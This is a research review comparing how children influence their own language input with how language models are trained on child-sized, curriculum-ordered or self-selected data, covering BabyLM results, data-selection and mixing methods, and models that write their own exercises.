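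MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the experiment with adults online. In the easier version, the 52 participants in the first study showed a larger benefit from choosing than the 2014 experiment had found (effect size 0.73, compared with 0.47). A second study, with close to 200 participants, added yoked learners, who again did worse than the people whose examples they saw.

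The results for the harder version are less consistent. Choosing helped in the 2010 study and again in MacDonald and Frank's, but not in the 2014 experiment. Markant and Gureckis argue that people expect a rule about a single feature. When the real rule combines two, people design antennas to test the wrong idea, so their choices help them less. This explanation fits the lower accuracy in the harder version, but not the benefit of choosing in two of the three studies.

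Choosing can also hinder learning. In a yoked experiment in *Word learning from a tablet app*, some toddlers tapped on the object they wanted to hear named, and others of the same age heard the names those toddlers had chosen. The toddlers who didn't choose learned the words better. Those who chose were faster in a test with familiar words, but mostly on the first two questions, and probably because they had practised tapping. Choosing and tapping may have taken up attention that the toddlers needed for learning the words. Nobody has shown this, but it would explain why control helps university students using a mouse but not two-year-olds using a tablet.

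### What adults contribute

Adults respond to what a child is attending to, often within moments. *Endogenous oscillatory rhythms and interactive contingencies jointly influence infant attention* describes recordings of infants and caregivers playing together. Just after an infant turned to a new object, the caregiver's looks became shorter, then lengthened as the infant kept looking. When infants looked at objects for longer, caregivers vocalised for longer and varied their pitch more. The caregivers mostly reacted to changes in the infant's attention, as a private tutor would, though they still supplied the words.

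Adults also respond to infants' sounds and gestures. Aslin and Saffran (2025) note that parents rarely correct a child's grammar, but timely responses to babbling can shift an infant's sounds towards those of the parents' speech. Begus and colleagues cite evidence that caregivers are likely to name what infants point at, and that these are the names children are most likely to learn.

These findings show that adults adapt to what a child attends to and does. They leave open whether adults also adapt to what she knows, because a parent can name whatever the baby is looking at without knowing which words she understands. To test this, researchers would need to compare how parents talk about things their own child can and can't name.

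Adults sometimes order what a child sees for reasons unrelated to teaching. Smith and colleagues point out that small pieces of breakfast cereal are a common first finger food at 8 to 10 months, when babies could choke on a grape, and that grapes become common by age two. Parents choose the food for safety, but their choices also change what the child sees at every meal.

Recordings can overstate how much adults contribute, because researchers have mostly recorded parents in structured activities such as play sessions. During the rest of the day, parents talk less and use a much narrower range of words. The effect of caregivers' behaviour is also hard to establish. Forest (2024) reviews findings that infants whose caregivers behave more predictably tend to develop better later, and suggests that predictable experience teaches infants to attend to regular patterns and learn from them. However,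 the infants were not randomly assigned to their caregivers, so family circumstances or inherited differences could explain part of the link.

At school, individual children have much less influence over the order in which they learn things. This can be an advantage when they don't know what to look for. MacDonald and Frank cite Klahr and Nigam (2004), who found that primary-school children were poor at discovering for themselves how to design a controlled experiment. A child who doesn't know that she should change only one thing at a time is unlikely to choose the comparisons that would teach her this.

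Teaching can also limit children's own exploration, as it did in a study that Begus and colleagues cite. The best arrangement may combine instruction and exploration, and MacDonald and Frank tested which should come first. In their antenna task, some participants saw a round of random examples and then designed their own, while others did the reverse. Those who started with the random examples improved more and later designed more informative antennas, though the advantage was smaller with the harder rule. Participants who designed any antennas did better than those who designed none. MacDonald and Frank also cite evidence for the opposite order, including a word-learning experiment in which starting with active learning worked better and research in which pupils who first struggled with a problem got more out of the lesson that followed.

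### Learning without choosing

Infants also learn much from material they didn't choose. By 12 months they know the categories of speech sounds in their native language, which Aslin and Saffran attribute to merely listening to the speech around them. That speech includes conversations between other people, so infants probably learn some of this from talk they only overhear. Dupoux and colleagues describe how infants also become worse at telling apart the sounds of other languages between 6 and 12 months, and how they can distinguish monkey faces at 6 months but no longer at 9. In both cases, infants become better at what is common around them at the expense of what is rare.

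Experiments show this kind of learning under controlled conditions, with a sequence the infants can't influence. *Statistical Learning Across Development* describes one in which infants of 2, 5 and 8 months watched a continuous stream of six coloured shapes, which the researchers had grouped into three pairs. The second shape in a pair always followed the first, and any of the three pairs could come next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero on the second shape of each pair and 1.58 bits on the first. Infants of all three ages then looked longer at the same shapes in random order, so they must have noticed some of the pattern. The task is close to next-token prediction with a single token of context.

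The infants could still look away. A researcher can control what appears on the screen but not how much of it an awake infant takes in, so a truly passive infant is hard to find. The yoked design also works less well with infants than with students, because an infant who is shown what another infant chose can ignore it.

In *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech*, newborns heard streams of syllables while asleep, when they could not control their input by looking away. They detected which syllables tended to follow one another, but afterwards retained only the first syllable of each word. Exposure alone is evidently enough to start learning the patterns of a language, even if it leaves only a partial memory.

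This evidence doesn't contradict the experiments on pointing, because learning sound patterns and learning word meanings are different problems. The pattern of sounds is in the speech itself, so any listener who hears enough of it can pick it up. The meaning of a new word depends on what the speaker is talking about, which a baby in a cluttered kitchen often can't tell. If she points at the cup or picks it up, the adult is likely to talk about the cup, and she hears the word while she is already looking at it.

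## Language models trained on child-sized or child-ordered input

A language model trained on transcripts of parents talking to children is in much the same position as the yoked students in Markant and Gureckis's antenna experiment. The children influenced what they heard by looking, pointing and babbling, but the model receives the resulting speech without choosing any of it. Researchers can use such a model to test whether the kind or order of input a child gets would also help a learner that can't choose. They can also try arrangements that no child could experience, such as transcripts ordered from the oldest age to the youngest.

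### How many words a child hears

The usual estimate of a child's language input is 100 million words. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) gives this as the total for an English-speaking child up to the age of about 12, which works out to about 23,000 words a day. At that rate, a five-year-old has heard about 42 million words. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024) gives a wider range, from tens to hundreds of millions of words.

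Developers count tokens instead of words. The table uses a common rule of thumb for English, that a token is three quarters of a word. The figure for Chinchilla comes from the website of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text.

| Learner | Amount of language | Multiple of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Child up to about 12 | 100 million words | 1 |
| Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022 | 1.4 trillion words | 14,000 |
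| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 4.1 trillion words | 41,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger model | 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words | 250,000 |

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, which reports on the 2023 competition, estimated that language models train on three or four orders of magnitude more language data than children receive. That estimate is now too low for the largest models.

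A model needs less text to learn a language than these ratios suggest, because much of its training data is code, mathematics or facts that no child knows. In the 2025 competition, some models trained on at most 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small models still fell well short of people on tests of language understanding.

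LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, argues that order is the main candidate to explain the gap. A child hears about an object, sees it, then hears about it again, whereas shuffling scatters related sentences throughout training. The evidence comes from arithmetic on remainders after division by 9,973. Two models that saw the examples in the same order on every pass reached 99.5% accuracy after 487 and 659 passes. A model that saw them in a new random order on each pass was still at 0.3% after 5,000 passes.

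That is a striking effect of order, but it gives little support to the argument about children. One of the two successful orders was random, and its only advantage was that it stayed the same. Neither a child nor a model in ordinary pre-training receives the same sequence of sentences hundreds of times.

### Starting small

The idea that starting simple helps with learning language is much older than large language models. In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an invented language. The network read one word at a time and carried forward a summary of the earlier words. Some sentences had relative clauses, so a verb might have to agree with a noun several words back.

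The network failed when Elman trained it on the full mixture from the beginning. It succeeded when he started with simple sentences and gradually raised the share of complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he erased its memory every few words at first, then lengthened the interval in stages. The second result drew attention because the input didn't change. A young child's short memory might have the same effect as a curriculum, without anyone simplifying what she hears.

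Rohde and Plaut came to the opposite conclusion in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999). They used the same kind of network and similar invented languages, but added restrictions on meaning, so that only certain nouns could go with certain verbs. Their networks learned the full language from the start, and beginning with simple sentences made them perform worse as the language became more like English. One likely reason is that the restrictions give the network extra clues about which noun belongs to a distant verb, and it misses them if complex sentences come late.

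Rohde and Plaut also found no advantage to starting simple when they tried to reproduce Elman's experiment more closely. They suspected that his network had struggled with the full language because its random starting weights were extremely small. If so, the simple start only made up for poorly chosen weights, and the result would be little evidence of how children learn. Both sides used tiny networks and invented languages, so neither result settles whether starting simple helps with real speech.

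### A childhood forwards, backwards and shuffled

Feng and colleagues tested the effect of training order using transcripts of real speech. They used the English part of CHILDES, a public collection of transcribed conversations with children. The English part has about 29 million words in 11,000 conversations. The transcripts give the child's age almost to the day, so the researchers could sort them by age instead of guessing which sentences were easy. They also had GPT-4 write TinyDialogues, an artificial collection of the same size with conversations for ages 2, 5, 10 and 15.

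They then trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on each collection in order of age, in reverse order and in random order. For CHILDES, they divided the sequence into five parts and trained on each part ten times before moving to the next. The table gives average accuracy over three runs on Zorro, a grammar test built around the vocabulary of speech to children. Guessing would score 50%.

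| Order | CHILDES | TinyDialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| Oldest first | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Random | 76.9% | 79.5% |

Starting with the youngest age didn't help with either collection. The differences were small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of more than one point for all three CHILDES orders. In a second test, the correlation between the model's word-similarity scores and people's ratings differed by at most 0.02 across the three orders.

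Order within a conversation mattered somewhat more. Shuffling the lines of each CHILDES conversation lowered the Zorro score from 78.3% to 77.3%, and the researchers report a clearer drop on word similarity. Shuffling had almost no effect on TinyDialogues, where lines average 13 words, compared with 4 in CHILDES, and so make more sense alone.

The test of age order has some weaknesses. About 90% of the CHILDES text covers ages two to five, so the sequence contains little from the first year of life. The text also combines conversations from many families, so no child heard them in this order. The model trained on each section ten times and never returned to it, so it could forget the simple speech it had started with, whereas parents keep using simple sentences as children get older. The researchers also tried RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both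 sides, but it barely learned anything from the divided data.

The kind of text made a larger difference than its order. With ordinary repeated training, the GPT-2 model scored 78.3% on Zorro after CHILDES, 81.0% after film and television subtitles, and 82.9% after BabyLM's mixture of speech, stories and encyclopedia articles. An earlier study had found that models learned more grammar from speech to children than from the same amount of Wikipedia. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) repeated that comparison in English, French and German, with two kinds of model and three tests, and got inconsistent results.

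Age order looks more promising for vision. Sheybani and co-workers trained models without labels on video from infants' head-mounted cameras. According to Feng and colleagues, the models ended up performing better when trained in age order than in reverse. Sheybani's group traced the benefit to the youngest infants' views, which are simple and change slowly. That fits Smith and colleagues' account of how a baby's limited movement shapes what she sees. The comparison with reversed video shows that direction matters, but not that age order works better than shuffling. Transcripts may also have no counterpart to the youngest infants' simple, slowly changing views.

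### Four years of BabyLM

The BabyLM competition has given many research groups a reason to try child-like training. In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) offered two tracks with fixed collections of 10 million and 100 million words, and hoped participants would explore methods such as curriculum learning. A third track also allowed other kinds of data. Later editions let participants assemble their own text within the same word limits.

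The first competition drew more than 30 submissions. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) counts 18 models in the 100-million-word track (Strict) of the second competition, in 2024, and 32 in the 10-million-word track (Strict-Small). GPT-BERT won both tracks by combining next-token prediction with filling in hidden words. In 2025, 15 participants entered 32 models.

Curricula have been popular throughout the challenge but have rarely won. The 2023 winner of the third track is a partial exception. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, it trained on one source at a time and randomly reordered the sources on each pass, so the text was grouped by source but did not progress from easy to hard. In 2025, curriculum learning was again the most common approach, but Charpentier and colleagues found that the best entries changed the model's design or its training objective instead. The winners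 included a diffusion model, a mixture-of-experts model and a model fine-tuned on instructions.

One 2025 winner was trained to fill in hidden tokens, and the software increasingly hid those the model predicted least well. The model's errors therefore affected which tokens it had to predict within a passage, but not which passage came next.

A competition is a poor test of training order, because entries also differ in size, text and settings. A curriculum could improve a weak model that still ranks low. In Wilcox (2025), the organisers conclude from the first edition that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-sized amount of text, but not yet by means that are plausible for people.

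In 2025, the organisers also limited each model to about ten passes through its text. More passes had improved scores the year before, which favoured groups with more computers, and the organisers considered hundreds of repetitions unrealistic for a child.

### Adding a teacher

The BabyLM organisers added an interaction track in 2025 to make training less passive. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) presents the track as a way to encourage learning from a teacher, with material adapted to the student. A larger model could correct or score the small model's writing, or write new text in response. The small model could read at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million.

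The organisers' example system trained a small model in 20 rounds. In each round, the small model read the first half of a passage and wrote a continuation, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters corrected its grammar, coherence and relevance. The small model trained first on the corrected passage, then on the difference between its own continuation and the Llama model's version. Its writing so affected the text it learned from, as a child's babbling affects her parents' replies, but the software picked the passages at random.

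The winning system had the small model continue stories, and the teacher scored the continuations for readability, coherence and creativity. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) reports the model's results before and after this stage and compares them with those of a model trained only to predict text. The table gives the average of each model's scores on language tasks and on similarity to human behaviour.

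| 2025 track | Best new model | Best model supplied by the organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 39.0 | 43.5 |
| Strict-Small | 42.3 | 37.4 |
| Interaction | 37.6 | 37.3 |

The story-writing model scored only 0.3 points higher than the organisers' interactive example, and both scored far below the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, which learned from text alone. Interaction may still have helped slightly at equal size, since the organisers' example used the same small design as a plain GPT-2 that scored 36.2. But those two models' training also differed in other ways, and only four participants entered the track.

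In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) merged interaction into the two main tracks for the fourth edition, because few entries had used it and none of those had beaten the best text-only models. They also added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The workshop meets in late October 2026, so for now the evidence comes from individual entries.

*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) ranked first in the multilingual track when the paper was submitted, scoring 11 points above its starting model. Edman and Fraser had a large language model summarise and translate the English text, used a larger network, and replaced word pieces with single characters. None of these changes involves the order of the training data, and rewriting by a large model makes the text less like what a child hears.

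*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a Strict entry that used a curriculum to change how the text was divided, but not its order. A marker separated every line for the first six of ten passes, then only whole documents for the last four. This raised the score on an extra set of grammar questions by 8.5 points and slightly lowered it on the main set.

*Language Exposure Matters* (Hwang, Edman and Fraser, 2026) tests order more directly. Its models had about 110 million parameters and trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in three languages, one of which made up 50% to 90% of the text. One version mixed the languages throughout, while the other started with the main language alone and then used equal amounts of all three. Both versions used the same text the same number of times.

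Mixing the languages scored higher than staging them in all 15 comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck even with one run each. With 80% English, the staged model averaged 3.3 points less, mostly because it scored 40.8 instead of 46.6 in Dutch and 40.2 instead of 44.4 in Chinese. The learning rate may explain part of this gap. The second stage continued the first stage's schedule, so if the rate was falling, the model saw Dutch and Chinese when updates were already smaller. Hwang and colleagues based the staged training on children who learn a second language later, but they don't claim that their models represent bilingual people.

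### An order from another model's training

Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, suspected that curricula had given disappointing results because people were judging how difficult the text was. A long sentence or a rare word may be hard for a child but easy for a model, so they used a model's own training to decide the order of the data.

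They first trained a model on 10 million words in random order and saved it after each of ten passes. For each saved version, they calculated every text's gradient. If the gradients of two texts point the same way, an update on one also improves predictions on the other. A text's influence is its average agreement with all the texts:

influence of z = average over all texts z′ of cos(g(z), g(z′))

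Here g is the gradient, and the cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. If there were only three texts, and the first had a cosine of 0.8 with the second and −0.2 with the third, the first text's influence would be (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.53, where the 1 is its cosine with itself. Typical texts have higher influence than odd ones, so high influence is closer to "easy" than to "hard".

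The researchers then trained a new model from scratch and sorted the texts for each pass by the scores from the matching pass of the first run. They compared ten such designs with random order and three older curricula on three text collections and two kinds of model, RoBERTa and Llama, training 84 models in all. The largest gain over random order in average test accuracy was 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa and 4.62 for Llama.

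Both figures need caution. The 12.42 points came from a design that dropped the least influential half of the texts on each pass and shuffled the rest, so it tested selection more than order. The paper says elsewhere that this design lowered scores because over 90% of the remaining text was speech to children. The RoBERTa model trained in random order was also weak, at 46.6%, and one trained in a hand-made order from children's speech to books scored 11.77 points higher. The random-order Llama run behind the 4.62 figure ended training with a higher loss on held-out text than it started with, so some of the gain may come from avoiding a bad run. Each combination had only one run.

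Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting text by influence helps because it puts similar texts in the same batch, not because it resembles a child's development. Sorting from low to high influence worked no more consistently than sorting from high to low, which is hard to explain if the models needed an easy start. The successful orders also went through all the text on every pass, and the share of children's speech hardly changed over time. Designs that moved from one level of influence to another over the whole run, without going back, did worse, by 3 to 5 points for some Llama models.

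The first model's state determined the order of the second model's training data, and nothing the second model learned could change it. To give the second model any control, the researchers would have to recalculate the scores as it learned.

### What a null result leaves open

Feng and colleagues found no benefit when they compared training in age order with training in the reverse order. This weakens the explanation that children learn efficiently because their input comes in an order that would help any learner. They suggest that the explanation may instead lie in how children learn, perhaps including how they interact with their input.

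Their experiment can't test that suggestion because all three orders contained the same conversations, which the children had already influenced. Any effect of the children's choices on the material was therefore the same in each order. Infants also choose from moment to moment, by turning to a cup or pointing at it, whereas sorting by age changes the order on a scale of years. A transcript may contain the word "cup" without showing that the child was holding one.

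The yoked students are another reason for caution, since they gained nothing from examples that had helped the people who designed them. Likewise, the order of a child's input might have suited what that child knew at the time but be no better than a random order for a network that has learned different things.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports in its title a difference that could have several explanations. Children might speed up because they get better at obtaining useful input, because the words they know help them work out new ones, or because their memory matures. Training a model on a fixed set of transcripts can't distinguish between these explanations, since the model can't influence what input it receives.

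## Systems in which a model influences its own training data

A model that trains on fixed transcripts can't influence what it reads next the way a baby can influence what it hears by pointing. Other systems give a model some influence over training text, mostly indirect. A finished model may select pages for a new one, or an engineer may write a rule that uses the new model's loss to pick its next batch. In a few recent experiments, models write their own exercises.

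### Text that other models grade or write

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters grade about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to predict the grades, ran it over 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages that scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%. Models trained on these pages scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for models trained on the same amount of unselected text. On a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 46% to 57%.

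Researchers still wrote the grading rule. They told the Llama model to look for material at primary and middle school level, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. The grading was also finished before the new models started training, so nothing they learned could affect it.

Models also write pre-training text. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes using a model to rephrase factual passages. Training for ten passes on the original text gave 23.8% accuracy on short factual questions, ten passes on a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass on each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. The developers still decide which facts the new model is trained on.

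### AI systems in the laboratory

Models now also do some of the research behind new models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much its model Claude performs of the company's AI research and development. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At this level, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, at which the AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

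Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that full autonomy would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement.

The index is a prototype based on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Outsiders can do little to check such figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

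The 26% covers research and development as a whole, so it isn't the share of training-data decisions that Claude makes. Even if Claude selected every document for the next model, that model would still train on a list it didn't choose, as models do now.

### Choosing text by what the model can still learn

An engineer can instead write a rule that depends on the model being trained. The simplest such rule picks the texts on which the model's loss is highest. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) traces this idea to work by Loshchilov and Hutter in 2015 and notes that the rule also picks corrupted data.

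Mindermann and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (2022). They train a second model, called the reference model, on a separate set of texts. The score of a candidate text is its reducible loss:

reducible loss = current model's loss − reference model's loss

Here are three texts with invented losses.

| Text | Current model | Reference model | Reducible loss |
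|---|---|---|---|
| Licence notice that appears on thousands of pages | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random digits from a lottery | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Explanation of how canal locks work | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

A rule based on loss alone would pick the lottery digits. Reducible loss is highest for the text about canal locks, because the reference model shows that a model can learn to predict that text better. The licence notice scores low because the current model has already learned it.

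The subtraction follows from Bayes' rule. Let D be the text the model has already trained on, z a candidate text, and H a held-out set that represents what the developers want the model to be good at. The best candidate is the one that would most raise the probability of H, and

log p(H | D, z) − log p(H | D) = log p(z | D, H) − log p(z | D)

The left side is how much training on z would help the model predict H. The right side is how much training on H would help it predict z, which equals the current model's loss on z minus the loss of a model that had also trained on H. Developers would have to retrain this second model after every batch, so Mindermann and colleagues replaced it with a reference model trained once, on H alone.

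The current model's loss affects which text comes next, but the engineers choose the formula, the candidates and H. If H consisted of court rulings, the text about canal locks might score much lower.

Mindermann and colleagues needed one eighteenth as many updates to match the accuracy of ordinary shuffled training on a large collection of clothing photographs from the web. Many of the photographs are mislabeled, which gave an unusually large advantage to a method that avoids noise. In *Rho-1* (2024), Lin and colleagues applied the same subtraction to individual tokens. Their models received every passage in full but were trained only on the tokens with the highest reducible loss. After further training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical text, accuracy on mathematics tests was up to 30 percentage points higher than with the ordinary loss.

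### What selection costs

To score a text, the software has to run the model over it. If that takes one unit of computing, working out the update takes roughly two more, so ordinary training uses about three units per text. If the software scores ten candidates and trains on the best one, it uses ten units for scoring and two for the update. That is four times as much computing per update, so selection saves computing only if the model needs fewer than a quarter as many updates. The reference model requires additional computing.

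Selection also uses up text. A developer would need 330 trillion candidate tokens to train on the best tenth of them in a run as long as the larger DeepSeek-V4 model's. Keeping half the candidates takes less computing, adding about a third to each update, but gives the selection rule much less to choose from.

*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) compared training methods, including reducible-loss selection, on the older language models BERT and T5. Each method had the same computing budget. Their advantages disappeared when the baseline was ordinary training with a learning rate that decayed fully by the end of the budget. As in the experiments on sorted text, a poorly chosen learning rate in the baseline can make another method look better than it is.

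Much of the later work therefore tries to select data with fewer resources. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses no separate reference model. It estimates the held-out loss from the current model's ability to learn from examples in its input, and it can update the scores as the model changes. The method in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* needs no held-out set. It compares each example's gradient with those of the other examples in the batch. Schoenegger and colleagues' influence score, by contrast, included each text's perfect agreement with itself, which helps odd texts as much as typical ones.

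Those two methods are for fine-tuning, but others select text during pre-training. *OPUS* (2026) does so at every update, guided by a held-out set. *ESLM* (2025) sets its cut-off from the scores in the current batch, because a fixed cut-off that works early in training would let little text through once the loss had fallen. *DAiSy* (2026) gets information about which texts are useful from calculations that training performs anyway. It uses this information to fit a simple linear scorer, which selects from a window of candidates. The paper includes a comparison at equal compute, which is necessary to support any claim of efficiency.

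### Changing the mixture in response to the model

Choosing among sources takes less compute than choosing individual texts. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes offline methods, which set each source's share of the training data separately from the main model's training, from online methods, which change the shares as the main model trains. Olmo 3's trials with small models were offline.

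*Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (Albalak and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of which data source to train on next as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. She has to balance playing the one that has paid best so far against trying the others. Here each data source is a machine, and the model's loss on a batch from that source takes the place of the payout. A high loss counts as a good result, on the assumption that the model has more to learn from that source.

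The software keeps a running reward Rᵢ for each source i. It divides each loss by the source's current share, so that sources it rarely samples don't seem less rewarding than they are. With K sources and a minimum share of ε, the share of source i is

(1 − Kε) × exp(εRᵢ) / [exp(εR₁) + … + exp(εR_K)] + ε

Suppose there are two sources, code with a reward of 1 and novels with a reward of 2.5, and ε is 0.1. Code gets 47% of the next batches and novels 53%. The minimum share keeps the software sampling both sources, so it detects any change in their rewards.

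Albalak and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on The Pile. It reached the next-best method's final perplexity in 19% fewer updates, and calculating the reward added almost no time because training produces the losses anyway. Like all rules that favour data with high loss, however, this one could keep favouring novels, whose loss may stay high because their next words are hard for anyone to predict.

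Other mixing methods have had less favourable results. *Aioli* (2024) tested four of them, including the one in *Data Mixing Laws*, against taking equal amounts from every source. None was consistently better, and some runs were up to 6.9 perplexity points worse. The paper attributes this to wrong assumptions about how changing the mixture affects the loss. A method that estimated this effect during training beat equal shares on all six collections tested, but by only 0.27 points on average.

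*TiKMiX* (2025) measures how much each data source would help the model at its current stage and changes the mixture accordingly. It reports that the most useful mixture shifts as training proceeds, and that one version improved results by an average of 2% across nine tests. In *AC-ODM* (2025), a second program learns from experience how to set each source's share of the data, using information about the model's current state. Engineers still choose the second program's goal, but they no longer write the rule for setting the shares.

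*DataFlex* (2026) lets researchers compare such methods within one training program. In its set-up for seven sources, the online bandit method trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model once. DoReMi, an offline method, first trains two 0.5-billion-parameter models to find each source's share of the training data. If each of these used as much text as the main model, together they would add about two thirds to the training compute. With a much larger main model, the extra compute would be proportionally small, so the online method saves the largest share of compute in small experiments.

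### Models that write their own exercises

A model has more influence when it writes the training text itself. The main experiments of this kind start from pre-trained models, which can already write a question or a summary.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of its implications. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the notes, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The researchers then train the original model to write more notes like the ones that led to the best answers. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters after two rounds.

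| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before learning to write better ones | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after learning to write better ones | 47.0% |

The model learned to write notes that helped it about as much as notes written by a much larger model. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, a smaller model also chose some of its own training settings, including the learning rate. It solved 72.5% of the puzzles this way, compared with 20% before it learned to choose. But the researchers had selected a small set of puzzles they knew a model could solve with this kind of training.

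SEAL also takes a lot of compute, since testing each set of notes requires 30 to 45 seconds of fine-tuning and question answering. When the model learned one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. The researchers still supplied the passages, the questions and the rule for a good answer.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model sets its own problems too. It proposes a short computer program with an input, and then has to predict the output. In other problems it has to find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the program shows whether the answer is right. The model also gets a reward for proposing problems of suitable difficulty:

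reward for a problem = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

The reward is zero if all attempts fail or all succeed. It is 0.25 if six out of eight attempts succeed and 0.875 if only one does. The rule therefore gives the highest reward to problems that the model can only just solve, which are harder than the moderately surprising events that infants watched longest.

A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a lot of code gained an average of 10.2 points on coding and mathematics tests, without using any human-written problems in this stage. This system gives the learner more control than any described so far, since both the problems it writes and its success rate determine what it practises next. But the researchers chose programming, the three kinds of problem and the reward.

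If no program checks the answers, the model may learn its own mistakes. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model wrote mathematics questions and another answered them, and the most common answer counted as correct. Scores rose at first. But as the questions became harder, the share of these common answers that were actually right fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

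### Systems A, B and M

In March 2026, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik proposed a machine that could decide whether to read, practise or ask for help, which none of the methods above allows. The proposal divides the machine into three parts. System A learns by observing, and next-token prediction is one of their examples. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens, as a toddler does when learning to walk. System M, for "meta-control", decides which of the two runs, what data it gets and whether it is learning or only using what it has already learned.

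System M monitors a few simple signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or, in a robot, the energy left in the battery, but doesn't process the text or images itself. It then opens and closes connections among System A, System B, the outside world and a memory of past experience. A rise in uncertainty might make it replay a stored experience or look for a teacher. Systems A and B can also help each other. A identifies what it can't yet predict, and B turns the eyes or the camera towards it.

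Dupoux and colleagues argue that today's models lack all this because engineers do it for them. They call learning "outsourced" because people collect the data, set the order of the stages, watch the measurements and adjust the recipe. After release, they write, models learn "essentially nothing" from what they encounter. This account is accurate for ordinary pre-training, but the methods above automate parts of the engineers' work. Dupoux and colleagues cite active learning and programs that adjust task difficulty as fragments of a System M, and argue that a single system combining them is still missing.

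Since System M would be fixed during the machine's lifetime, something else has to design it. Dupoux and colleagues propose to imitate evolution. An inner loop lets a machine learn for a simulated lifetime, and an outer loop scores the result and adjusts the starting design. People would create only the environments and the measure of success. Each lifetime gives the outer loop one data point, so the method might need millions of lifetimes. Training one 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model cost about $2.75 million, so a million such runs would cost about $2.75 trillion. Dupoux and colleagues therefore call for far more efficient learners and for environments that start simple. They say fully autonomous systems are "probably decades away".

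Ganguli (2026), in *TFGN*, claims to have built the first working version of Systems A and M in a language model, with about 398 million parameters. One component predicts the model's next internal state, and another changes the size of each update according to how wrong that prediction was. When the model trained on three subjects in turn, its perplexity on earlier subjects rose by an average of 1.1%, compared with 6.0% for a previous version of the system. Ganguli doesn't reveal how the mechanism works, so nobody can check the result from the paper. The system controls how much the model learns from each text but doesn't choose which text comes next, and it has no System B.

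### How anyone would tell

Dupoux and colleagues suggest judging such machines by how fast they learn, for example by how many hours of speech they need to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis (*The Evaluation Trap*, 2026) objects that this wouldn't show whether a machine had chosen its own data, because a model could also pass by learning very efficiently from a shuffled corpus. He recommends comparing a machine's choices with those of an externally controlled one, and cutting the link between its actions and its input to see whether it learns less well.

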